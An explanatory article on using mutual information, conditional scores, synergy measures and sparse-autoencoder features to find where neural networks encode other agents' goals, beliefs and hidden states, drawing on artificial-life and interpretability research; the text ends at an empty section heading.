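# Using mutual information to find where a neural network encodes the states of other agents

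## What does it mean for a network to carry information about another agent?

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces the average uncertainty about another. Researchers use it to find which parts of a neural network vary with some feature of the world. Sometimes that feature is a fact about another agent, such as an opponent's next target or what a teammate believes about a room it has not entered. A high score suggests that the network carries information about that agent, and computing the score separately for each part of the network suggests where.

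The simplest case has two agents. The observing agent is run by a neural network whose internal activity a researcher can record. The other agent has some private state that affects its behaviour. The observing agent can't access that state directly and sees at most the other agent's actions and their shared surroundings.

*Evolution of Social Representation in Neural Networks* (Arnold, Suzuki and Arita, 2013) describes a minimal version of this. Agents meet in pairs, and both receive the same environmental state, a string of three bits that changes at every time step. The other agent also has a private "mental state" of three more bits and chooses its action based on both strings. The observing agent has to predict that action before seeing it. A randomly generated rule fixes the best action for each combination of environment and mental state, so the task doesn't model a particular activity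 such as hunting or bargaining. To predict well in an environment where it has not yet watched the other agent, the observing agent has to extract something about the private string from the other agent's earlier choices.

A network's hidden units lie between the units that receive its input and the units that give its output. A hidden unit's activation is its value at a given moment. In a recurrent network, activations feed back into the network at the next time step, so a hidden unit can reflect earlier events. This matters because learning much about an agent usually requires watching it for a while.

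The target variable is the feature of the other agent that the researcher looks for in the network. It may be a goal, such as which of two doors the agent is heading for, or a belief, such as where it thinks the food is, which can differ from where the food actually is. It may also be the agent's skill, such as how often it blunders, or any hidden state without an everyday name, like the three private bits above. Much of this vocabulary comes from psychology, where "theory of mind" means the capacity to understand others' internal states and so predict what they will do. *Towards a theory of mind in simulated robots*, an evolutionary robotics paper, lists those states as intentions, goals and beliefs.

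The calculation compares the activations with the true value of the target variable, so the researcher needs that value on every trial. This is easy in a simulation, because the other agent's state is stored in the computer's memory. It is much harder when the other agent is a person, and if the variable is a belief, the researcher may have to guess.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable. If the target variable $T$ takes values $t$ with probabilities $p(t)$, its entropy in bits is

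$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

If the other agent's goal is equally likely to be left or right, the goal has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent goes left on 80% of trials, the entropy drops to 0.72 bits, because "left" is a fairly safe guess. If it always goes left, the entropy is zero. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* uses a fair die as its example. Six equally likely outcomes give an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. Learning that the roll is even leaves three possibilities, or about 1.58 bits, so it provides 1 bit of information.

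Mutual information is the same subtraction, averaged over everything the observer might hear. Let $U$ be the activation of a hidden unit. Then

$$I(T;U) = H(T) - H(T|U) = \sum_{t,u} p(t,u)\log_2\frac{p(t,u)}{p(t)\,p(u)}$$

Here $H(T|U)$ is the average uncertainty about the target that remains once the unit's value is known. The sum on the right compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables were independent. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) describes information as whatever lets one predict a system more accurately than one could without it.

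The formula implies that mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing the unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the goal by the same amount as the reverse. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a unit that is only ever on or off carries at most 1 bit about anything. In the task of Arnold and colleagues, no such unit could encode all of a three-bit mental state whose values were equally likely.

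### A unit that matches the goal on 80% of trials

Suppose the other agent's goal is left or right with equal chance, and a hidden unit in the observing agent's network is either off or on. Off goes with left and on goes with right. The unit matches the goal on 80% of trials, whichever the goal is. Over many trials the four combinations turn up in these proportions:

| | Unit off | Unit on |
|---|---|---|
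| Goal left | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Goal right | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Someone who has not read the unit faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal. Someone who finds the unit off can put the probability of "left" at 0.8, and the uncertainty that remains is

$$h(0.2) = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is $p$. Finding the unit on leaves the same amount. The mutual information is therefore $1 - h(0.2) \approx 0.28$ bits. Summing over the table gives the same answer: $0.8\log_2(0.40/0.25) + 0.2\log_2(0.10/0.25)$, which is $0.54 - 0.26$.

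An 80% match gives only 0.28 bits because a coin toss already matches half the time, and mutual information rises slowly as accuracy moves above chance. A 90% match gives 0.53 bits, and only a perfect match gives the full bit. A unit that is wrong on 80% of trials also gives 0.28 bits, since a reader can invert its output.

Match rates can also mislead. If an agent goes left on 80% of trials, a unit that is always off matches the goal 80% of the time when "off" is read as "left". Its mutual information with the goal is still zero, because reading the unit doesn't help predict the goal.

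### Dependences that correlation misses

The correlation coefficient would have found the unit in the table, where it is 0.6, but it misses others. Suppose the other agent is either hunting or resting, with equal chance. A hidden unit stays at 0 while the agent rests. While the agent hunts, the unit goes to +1 or −1, equally often, depending on which side the agent approaches from. The average activation is 0 in both conditions, so the correlation between the unit and hunting is exactly zero. But an activation of 0 always means resting and ±1 always means hunting, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

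Hidden units can easily behave like this, since nothing in training pushes them towards linear relationships with the variables a researcher wants to study. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, recommend information measures for brain recordings because they capture nonlinear interactions and require no assumptions about the structure of the data. However, the score doesn't show the direction or shape of the relationship. A researcher who finds a value of 0.28 bits still has to plot the activations to see whether the unit goes up or down when the goal changes.

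### Taking a third variable into account

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables for someone who already knows a third, $Z$:

$$I(T;U|Z) = H(T|Z) - H(T|U,Z) = H(T,Z) + H(U,Z) - H(Z) - H(T,U,Z)$$

A term such as $H(T,Z)$ is the entropy of the two variables taken as a pair.

Conditioning on the observing agent's sensors can lower the mutual information between a hidden unit and another agent's state. For example, if the other agent carries a lamp that shows its goal, and a hidden unit copies the observing agent's light sensor, the unit has 1 bit of mutual information with the goal but none conditional on the sensor. Marstaller and colleagues compare such copying to a camera, whose inputs fully determine its internal states. Their measure of representation, R, includes only the information that internal states hold about the environment beyond what the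 current sensor readings provide.

Conditioning on the environment can also raise the mutual information. In a simplified version of Arnold and colleagues' prediction task, the private state and the environment are one bit each, both set by fair coin flips, and the other agent outputs 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree. A hidden unit that records only the action has zero mutual information with the private bit, because an action of 1 is equally likely under either private state. Given the environment, though, the action determines the private bit, and the formula gives $2 + 2 - 1 - 2 = 1$ bit. A network with the action in one unit and the environment in another therefore contains the whole private bit, but both units score zero when a researcher tests them one at a time.

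### Processing cannot add information

A network can only work with what reaches it. The data processing inequality makes this exact. Suppose the target variable $T$ affects some observations $Y$, and the unit's activation $U$ depends on $T$ only through $Y$, which one writes as a chain $T \to Y \to U$. Then

$$I(T;U) \le I(T;Y)$$

The proof is short, and *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) sets it out for a class label and a function of the inputs. One can split the information that $Y$ and $U$ jointly hold about $T$ in two ways, depending on which of them one reads first:

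$$I(T;Y) + I(T;U|Y) = I(T;U) + I(T;Y|U)$$

Because all of $U$'s information about $T$ comes from $Y$, $U$ adds nothing about $T$ once $Y$ is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. So $I(T;Y)$ is at least as large as $I(T;U)$, and the two are equal only when $Y$ adds nothing about $T$ once $U$ is known.

Suppose the observing agent gets one glimpse of the other agent's movement, and the glimpse indicates the goal correctly 80% of the time. The glimpse carries 0.28 bits about the goal, and no hidden unit downstream of it can carry more. If a noisy unit copies the glimpse correctly 80% of the time, it matches the goal on 68% of trials ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), and its mutual information with the goal falls to about 0.10 bits.

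The data processing inequality still holds when the network has memory, but $Y$ must then include every observation the network has drawn on. If the agent gets three independent glimpses and a unit stores the majority verdict, that unit is right 89.6% of the time and carries about 0.52 bits. This is more than any single glimpse carries, but no more than the three carry jointly. $Y$ must also include any other source of information about the other agent. For example, if a clock both sets the other agent's goal and feeds the observing network, leaving the clock out of $Y$ will put the ceiling too low. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) includes this condition in its plain-language version of the theorem, which states that processing generally leaves one with less information "in the absence of additional information sources".

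Processing can still make information easier to use. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that renaming a variable's values one-to-one leaves its mutual information unchanged, while merging values can reduce it but never increase it. A reversibly scrambled record of the other agent's goal therefore has as much mutual information with that goal as a plain record does. A later layer of a network may hold slightly less information about the goal than an earlier layer, but in a form that is far easier to act on, and mutual information will reflect only the loss.

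Researchers often look for this information by training a probe, a small model (commonly a linear classifier) that predicts the target variable from a network's activations. Because a probe only processes the activations, on fresh trials it can extract only information that they already contain. The amount that a given class of probes can extract is the usable information for that class.

### Where the question came from

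Artificial-life researchers, who study evolution and behaviour in simulated creatures, approached this subject differently, by asking when evolved agents would come to model the private states of others at all. Some early studies looked at collision avoidance, as when two pedestrians each try to guess which way the other will step. Noble, Hebbron and colleagues put the question more generally in *Selection pressures for a theory-of-mind faculty in artificial agents*, presented at the ALife XII conference in 2010.

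Noble and colleagues borrowed a hierarchy of minds from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A zero-order agent only reacts to what it perceives. A first-order agent keeps an internal record of the environment, such as where it last saw a predator. A second-order agent also keeps track of the internal states of others (the predator is behind the tree, and my friend has not seen it), and a third-order agent models what others think about it. Noble and colleagues placed ten agents on a ring of ten locations. Each agent could see its own location and the two next to it, and payoffs depended on how many agents stood in the same place. They then introduced a mutant one order higher than the rest and checked whether it could invade the population.

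First-order agents did well across a broad range of conditions. Second-order agents became established only in very competitive environments, and even there they coexisted with first-order agents. The researchers concluded that explanations that trace theory of mind to cooperative hunting look weak, because where cooperative options are plentiful, selfish behaviour by everyone already leads to good outcomes and agents are under no pressure to model each other.

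This work does not seem to propose mutual information for finding models of others. The slides of the talk contain no information measure or hidden units, and the published item is a single page, 615, in dblp's *ALIFE 2010* proceedings listing. The experimenters also had no obvious use for such a measure, because they had fixed each agent's rung on the ladder in advance and so already knew which agents modelled others.

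The measure entered research on evolved agents through a related problem. Marstaller and colleagues evolved networks to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, then computed how many bits of information individual nodes held about features such as a block's size or direction. That world had no second agent, but the calculation is the same if the block's size is replaced with an opponent's goal.

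The question of location became pressing when researchers moved from built-in models to evolved ones. Arnold and colleagues complained in 2013 that earlier computational work, including the ALife XII study, had usually supplied the mechanism for representing other minds by hand. They evolved theirs from scratch, though some runs failed. In one successful run of 500,000 generations, the prediction score averaged 0.974 out of 1 over the last thousand generations, while an agent unable to learn could have reached 0.12 at best. These networks had clearly extracted some information about the private bits, but their behaviour did not show where it was, and the researchers left "where and how" the networks represented the partner's mental state to future work.

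They later had a partial answer. In *Using Second Order Learning to Evolve Social Representation (Theory of Mind)* (2015), they compared partners whose mental state stayed constant during an interaction with partners whose state kept changing, one bit at a time. They report in *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation* (2015) that when the state changed, small sets of connections came to encode individual bits of it, which the researchers could read and even alter. When the state stayed constant, the networks also learned effectively, but no such encoding was evident. Good prediction is therefore poor evidence that a network encodes the information in any one place. The bits were also encoded in connection strengths, which change during an agent's life in these networks, so a search limited to hidden-unit activations might have missed them.

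Sangati and Hofmann (2020), in *The Role of Co-Representations in Joint Tracking*, applied transfer entropy across two evolved agents. Their pairs, with eight neurons each, jointly steered a tracker to follow a moving target. Transfer entropy is a form of conditional mutual information that measures how much one signal's past helps predict another signal, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. They also conditioned on the positions of the target and tracker, so that the task itself could not account for the result. In the best pair of one population, no neuron they examined predicted the partner's motor output while the target was near the centre. Just before the target reached a border, where anticipating the partner matters more, all four examined neurons of one agent and one neuron of the other predicted the partner's motor output.

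Sangati and Hofmann leave open whether that amounts to representing the partner. When they replaced one live agent with a recording of its earlier output, the tracker moved almost as it had before. This suggests that each agent had evolved to depend on a reliable background contribution and was not responding to a live partner.

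## How are the hidden units that carry the information found?

To find which hidden units carry information about another agent, a researcher records the network at work, scores each unit against the other agent's state and then checks the highest scores. A typical procedure has six steps:

1. Run the observing agent through many episodes in which the target variable changes. At every time step, save each unit's activation together with the true value of the target variable.
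2. Choose a time lag, which is the number of steps between the moment the target variable takes a value and the moment one reads the unit.
3. Compute the mutual information between each unit and the target variable.
4. Repeat the calculation on surrogate data, shuffled to break any link between unit and target, and drop the units whose real scores are no higher than the shuffled ones.
5. Rank the units that remain.
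6. Recompute the scores of the top units on fresh episodes.

The recorded episodes need variety, because every unit scores zero if every opponent heads left. The fresh episodes matter because the highest scores in a long ranking are usually inflated by noise.

The lag matters most in networks with memory. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) evolved small networks to repeat a stream of random bits after delays of one to eight steps. In the simplest successful network, each bit passes from one memory unit to the next. A unit that holds the bit from three steps ago therefore has zero mutual information with the current input, but one bit of mutual information with the input at a lag of three. A researcher who tried only one lag would miss most of that network's memory.

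The scores also depend on the stage of the episode. In a second task, a variant of the block-catching described earlier, the right response depended on a block's direction as well as its size, and the networks could determine these only by observing the block over time. Bohm and colleagues scored the memory units over whole trials and again over the last quarter of each trial, and found more information in the last quarter. By then, a single unit in one network predicted the block's direction. But even the late scores were often far from perfect in networks that never made a mistake. The researchers suggest that an agent may store information outside its network, by moving to a position where its sensors show what it needs, or may discard the information once it has settled on an action. Information about an opponent's goal could also be present at some stages of an episode and absent at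 others, so scoring several stages separately is worthwhile.

### Reading the table of scores

With several target variables, the scores form a table. The one below uses invented numbers for four hidden units. Each target variable takes one of two equally likely values, so the maximum score is 1 bit.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent's goal | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
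| Other agent's belief about the food | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Other agent's skill | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Coin toss that neither agent sees | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The high scores in a row identify the candidate units for one target variable, such as units 1 and 2 for the goal. A unit's column shows what else it varies with. Unit 4 varies with both belief and skill, perhaps because skilled agents in these episodes more often have true beliefs. The coin toss is a control, and its row shows how large a score can get by chance. When the target variables have different entropies, dividing each score by the entropy of its row's variable makes the rows comparable.

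This table doesn't show whether units 1 and 2 hold the same half-bit about the goal or different parts of it, or whether unit 3 is useless or informative only in combination with another unit. Bohm and colleagues therefore gave their table a column for every subset of units, including single units, which makes 255 columns for eight memory units. They call the table a fragmentation matrix. The fragmentation of a target variable is the size of the smallest subset that holds a chosen share of the variable's entropy. A fragmentation of 1 means that a single unit is enough.

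### When the top units repeat one another

Suppose the other agent is heading for one of four equally likely places, which differ in side (left or right) and distance (near or far). Its destination has an entropy of 2 bits. Ten hidden units each indicate the side perfectly, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with the destination. An eleventh unit matches the distance on 90% of trials and has 0.53 bits. The ten top-ranked units together carry only 1 bit because they all indicate the side. Any one of them combined with the eleventh carries 1.53 bits.

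The usual remedy is greedy selection by conditional mutual information. This method selects the unit with the highest score, then rescores the others by how much information each adds once the first is known. The unit that adds the most is selected next, and the process repeats. In the example, the scores of nine units drop to zero after the first choice, while the eleventh unit keeps its 0.53 bits and is selected second.

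*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) gives a full version of this algorithm. It stops adding variables when none of those remaining adds more information than surrogate data would, then removes any that later choices have made unnecessary. Many older criteria need less computation because they compare only a few variables at a time. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) describes several of them as low-order approximations to the conditional criterion.

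The method can select a unit that carries no information about the other agent by itself. In a worked example by Wollstadt and colleagues, the target depends on a signal, and the candidate variables are the signal with some noise added, a poorer version of the same signal, and the noise itself. The algorithm selects the noisy signal first. It selects the noise second, even though the noise has no mutual information with the target, because the noise can then be subtracted from the noisy signal. It leaves out the poorer version, which adds no information. In an observing agent's network, a unit that tracked errors in the agent's own sensors could be selected for the same reason.

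Greedy selection also gives a short, incomplete list. It leaves out nine of the ten side units, and which one it includes depends on estimation noise. Removing the listed unit to test whether behaviour changes might therefore show no effect, because the other nine would still carry the information. Finding every unit that carries the information requires setting aside the chosen units and repeating the selection until it finds no more.

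### Units that score zero alone and one bit together

Greedy selection, which adds one unit at a time, can fail completely when information is spread over a pair of units. In the simplified prediction task described earlier, one unit holds the action and another holds the environment. The other agent's private bit is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Each unit alone has 0 bits of mutual information with the private bit, but together they give the full bit. Greedy selection therefore adds neither unit and stops with an empty list.

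Evolution repeatedly produced this case in the bit-repeating networks of Bohm and colleagues. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 reached perfect performance. In one of these networks, two memory units each carried no information about an output, but together they predicted it perfectly. One stored the exclusive-or of two successive input bits, and the other stored the later of the two. Combining them cancelled the later bit and left the earlier one, which the network had to output then.

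The researchers call such information encrypted because the arrangement is mathematically a one-time pad, a cipher in which a message is unreadable without a random key of the same length. The task did not reward secrecy. The network had evolved a cumbersome way to delay a bit, and Bohm and colleagues report that this method was not rare. In another perfect network, the smallest set that predicted one of the outputs had three units. On the block task, perfect networks with more complicated information flow lost more performance when mutated, so this kind of coding may be a disadvantage, though apparently not enough of one to prevent it from evolving.

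One way to catch such pairs is to start with the whole layer and remove units one at a time. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) does this with a 20-unit hidden layer in a network that recognises handwritten digits. At each step, the algorithm removes the unit whose removal loses the least information, counting only information about the digit that also reaches the network's output. Because both members of an exclusive-or pair are present at the start, removing either one causes a large loss.

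However, removal can miss redundant units. Hintze and Adami describe a case in which three units jointly relay the information and another two units also hold all of it. Removing any one of the five loses no information, because the other group is still intact, so chance decides which group remains. The final list correctly identifies a sufficient set of units but doesn't show that there was another.

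They also built a positive control, a network assembled from ten small ones, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise a single digit. They knew which pair of units handled which digit, and the algorithm identified the right pairs. In an ordinary network trained on all ten digits, the information about each digit was spread over many units, which the researchers call smearing. An ordinary trained network may therefore have no single "goal unit" to find.

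### The cost of searching every subset

Testing every subset would deal with both redundancy and synergy, but a layer of $n$ units has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, or about a million for the 20-unit layer. Hintze and Adami needed roughly 24 hours to score them all, while the removal algorithm took 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of the subsets held more information than the ones the algorithm chose. They estimate that the algorithm could handle 1,000 units in about a day. But with their 60,000 images, most joint states of 1,000 units would occur only once, and a state that occurs once always appears to determine the digit perfectly.

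To find only the smallest sufficient set, one can test single units first, then pairs, then triples, and stop at the first success. Bohm and colleagues search in this order. This works well for small networks, but in a large language model even testing all the pairs takes a lot of computation. In the biggest model that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), each layer has 16,384 neurons of the kind they examined, which makes about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples. With so many candidates, some will get high scores by chance.

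### Partial information decomposition

Researchers who want to know how much of a score is redundancy and how much is synergy often use partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two units hold about a target into four parts:

$$I(T;U_1,U_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(T;U_1) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 \qquad I(T;U_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$

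Red is the information that both units hold, Unq is what only one of them holds, and Syn is what only the two together provide. If no part is negative, two perfect copies of a one-bit goal give 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else, and the exclusive-or pair gives 1 bit of synergy. It follows from the equations that a unit's ordinary score is its unique plus its redundant information, and that its conditional score, given the other unit, is its unique plus its synergistic information. Wollstadt and colleagues use this to explain why the conditional score is the better guide when some units are already on the list.

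There are three equations but four unknowns. Subtracting the two single scores from the joint score gives synergy minus redundancy, but the two can cancel. Suppose both units indicate the side the other agent is heading for, and each also stores one of two bits whose exclusive-or gives the distance. Each unit then scores 1 bit and the pair scores 2 bits, so the difference is zero even though there is one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Separating redundancy from synergy requires a definition of redundancy from outside ordinary information theory.

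A common way to measure redundancy, described in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), is to take the smaller of the two single scores. If one unit indicates only the side and another only the distance, both score 1 bit, so this rule gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the units have nothing in common. Critics of the original 2010 measure likewise argued that it treated equal amounts of information as if they were the same information.

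Later measures avoid that problem but run into others. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no definition can keep three familiar properties of mutual information at once:

- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- A chain rule holds: redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about the first part plus redundancy about the second part once the first is known.

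Their counterexample is again an exclusive-or. Let the two units be independent fair bits, $U_1$ and $U_2$, let $X$ be their exclusive-or, and let the target be the pair $(U_1, X)$. Suppose we start with $U_1$. The second unit has no information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once $U_1$ is known, the first unit adds no information about $X$, so the total redundancy is still 0. Now suppose we start with $X$. Neither unit alone has any information about it, but once $X$ is known, each unit determines $U_1$ completely, so they share 1 bit. The redundancy is therefore 0 or 1 bit depending on the order in which we list the parts of the target, even though that order is only a matter of labelling.

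Matthias and colleagues consider the relabelling property the hardest to give up, which leaves a choice between allowing negative parts and violating the chain rule. The problem gets worse with more units. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems with identical parts but different totals, so in general the total cannot be recovered by adding the parts.

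Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Bohm and colleagues avoid the decomposition because they object to a quantity in the original definition that is not additive. Riedl and Rosas answer such concerns by arguing that many of the rival measures agree in practical cases, and that researchers should choose the one that suits their data. Joint and conditional scores seem safer for locating units, because nobody disputes their definitions. A claim that depends on the amount of synergy should at least hold under more than one definition.

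The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 for two units to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas list several ways to deal with this, such as computing only the part of interest, analysing small groups of units and averaging the results, or using a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) analysed pairs of attention heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. In a DeepSeek model, they used larger components called experts. Middle layers were mostly synergistic, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of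 components lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to redundant or random ones.

Their measure describes how the activity of two components carries forward in time. It has no target variable, so it doesn't locate information about any specific thing. Still, if information about other agents follows the same pattern, ranking units individually would miss more of it in the middle layers than elsewhere.

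### Scores depend on the choice of axes

Even a perfect search over subsets is limited to the units themselves. The activations of a layer of $n$ units can be described as a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one axis per unit, but different axes would describe the same point just as well.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is +1 when the other agent's goal is left and −1 when it is right. The second is +1 or −1 at random. The first scores 1 bit for the goal and the second scores 0 bits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the units with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. On half the trials the two original values disagree, so the sum is zero and gives no information about the goal. On the other half, the sum has the same sign as the first unit, which identifies the goal. The sum therefore scores 0.5 bits, and by the same reasoning so does the difference.

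The layer as a whole still holds exactly 1 bit, because the rotation is reversible, and reversible changes don't alter mutual information. Matthias and colleagues note that this also holds for continuous variables. But the information about the goal is now split, with half a bit in each unit, instead of all being in the first.

In some parts of a network, such as the residual stream of a language model, the usual axes are arbitrary. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. Rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour essentially the same, so a ranking of its individual coordinates means little. Other parts of a network apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which breaks this symmetry, so the individual units there are not an arbitrary choice of axes.

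Gurnee and colleagues tested whether that status makes a difference. They trained probes to recognise compound words such as "social security" from one neuron at a time, and compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best of a set of random directions. The neurons did better on held-out text. This is good evidence that neurons are better axes than random directions, although another set of directions could be better still.

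### Neurons that respond to many things

Earlier researchers had ranked neurons in language models by their mutual information with a label. Gurnee and colleagues list this as one of the standard scores. Two others are the difference between a neuron's average activation when a feature is present and when it is absent, and the size of the neuron's weight in a probe. The difference in averages is very fast to compute, but like correlation it would miss the hunting-or-resting unit described earlier. A probe may classify well even if its weights rank the neurons badly. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares two probe-based rankings with one that uses only statistics of the activations.

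Gurnee and colleagues used probes restricted to at most $k$ neurons to look for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text and the occupation of a person it names, but not anyone's goals or beliefs. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to specialise in one thing, such as French text. In early layers, they found many neurons that detected a phrase almost perfectly in the test set but also responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text.

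Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features. They occur when a network represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. In one sample, no single neuron cleanly detected "social security", but the sum of three polysemantic neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else.

A unit can look more specialised than it is when the recording leaves out some of its triggers. Suppose a unit turns on when the other agent's goal is left, and also whenever an alarm sounds. A researcher who recorded only episodes without an alarm would find that the unit scores a full bit for the goal, and would call it a goal unit. If an alarm sounds at random in half the episodes, the score falls to 0.31 bits. Adding rows to the table helps, but only for triggers that the researcher has thought of and that occur in the recording. Gurnee and colleagues say that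 rare triggers make it extremely difficult to prove that even their French neuron responds only to French.

### Sparse autoencoder features as units

Instead of accepting the network's own units, one can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which applies the method to a model that plays the board game Othello, gives the quantity that training minimises:

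$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version and $h$ is the list of features. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises large or numerous active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This is meant to make each feature respond to one thing, even where the neurons respond to many.

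One can score these features against another agent's goal the same way as neurons. By the data processing inequality, they cannot hold more information about the goal than the layer does, but one high-scoring feature can still better show where the network encodes the goal than a dozen low-scoring neurons.

However, the features depend on the autoencoder's starting weights and size. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights share just some of their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that small autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, and that features in large ones often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones.

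Splitting a feature into narrower ones can lower the score of each. Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature that is active whenever the other agent's goal is left, and this feature scores 1 bit. A larger autoencoder might replace it with two features, one for "left and nearby" and one for "left and far away", each active on a quarter of trials. Each scores only 0.31 bits, though together they still give the full bit. A ranking by score would put the goal near the top for the small autoencoder and possibly far down the list for the large one, even though the network under study is the same. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other ways to find basic units or choosing the autoencoder's size to suit the task.

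## Is the information about the other agent, or about something that goes with it?

A hidden unit can have high mutual information with another agent's goal while encoding only something that correlates with that goal. It may encode the state of a lamp that the other agent carries, or the observing agent's own goal, which limits what the other agent's goal can be. If the target variable is a belief, the unit may track the state of the world instead of the belief, since most beliefs are true. The mutual information can also come from the observing agent's own actions, if they affect what the other agent does.

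The usual check is to record the variable that goes with the other agent's state and recompute the score as mutual information conditional on that variable. If the unit only copies that variable, the conditional score is zero.

### Subtracting what the sensors show

The representation measure R applies this check to the sensors. Let $E$ be the state of the environment, $M$ the agent's internal states and $S$ its current sensor readings. Together, $M$ and $S$ hold $I(E;M,S)$ bits about the environment, and the sensors alone hold $I(E;S)$. R is the difference, which by the chain rule is a conditional mutual information:

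$$R = I(E;M,S) - I(E;S) = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) - H(E|M,S)$$

*Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015) describes R as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed".

The camera comparison by Marstaller and colleagues shows what this subtraction removes. A camera's sensor readings $S$ determine the stored picture $M$, so $H(M|S) = 0$. Since $R$ cannot exceed $H(M|S)$, it is also zero, however detailed the picture is. The ordinary mutual information between the picture and the scene could still be very large.

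Conditioning on the current sensor reading rules out copying in the present, but not passive storage of the past. If someone puts the lens cap on while the camera still holds a picture of the room, the sensor reading is blank but the picture still matches the room, so R is high. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) refers to the same limit when it describes R as discounting what an agent copies from the environment "at a particular time step".

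Marstaller and colleagues also argue that a camera doesn't have representations because a representation's content depends on the system's goals, whereas a camera stores everything in the same way. The formula for R doesn't include goals, so they had to show by experiment that R correlates with good performance.

Conditioning on the whole history of sensor readings would also rule out stored readings as an explanation, but it would hide any real encoding of the other agent. In a network with a fixed starting state and no internal randomness, that history determines every activation, so the conditional score is always zero. Anything an agent has learned about another agent came through its sensors, so the researcher has to decide which readings count as a rival explanation and which count as evidence the agent was supposed to use.

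### When conditioning raises the score

One can also write R as the ordinary score minus a three-way term:

$$R = I(E;M) - I(E;M;S)$$

The three-way term is how much the ordinary score drops once the sensors are known. When it is negative, R is larger than the ordinary score. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) report in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* that the term is mostly negative in evolved agents.

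This can happen with a moving agent. Suppose the other agent walks around a ring of three positions, one step per turn, clockwise or anticlockwise with equal chance, and may start anywhere. A hidden unit stores the agent's previous position, and the sensors show its current one. Neither position alone has any mutual information with the direction of travel, but the two together determine it. The unit therefore has 0 bits of mutual information with the direction on its own, and 1 bit given the sensors. This is the synergy described in the last section, except that one of the two pieces of information is in the sensors instead of the hidden layer.

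The same arithmetic can produce a meaningless score. Suppose two agents each pick one of two doors by a coin toss, and a hidden unit in the first agent's network records that agent's choice. The unit has no information about the other agent's choice. But if the researcher conditions on whether the two later collided, the unit's score rises to one full bit, because they collide only if they picked the same door, and always do if they did. The researcher can work out the other agent's choice, but the network could not have done so when it chose. A rise under conditioning is therefore informative about the network only if the network has access to the conditioning variable at that moment, as it does with current sensor readings but not with later outcomes.

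### The block-catching experiment

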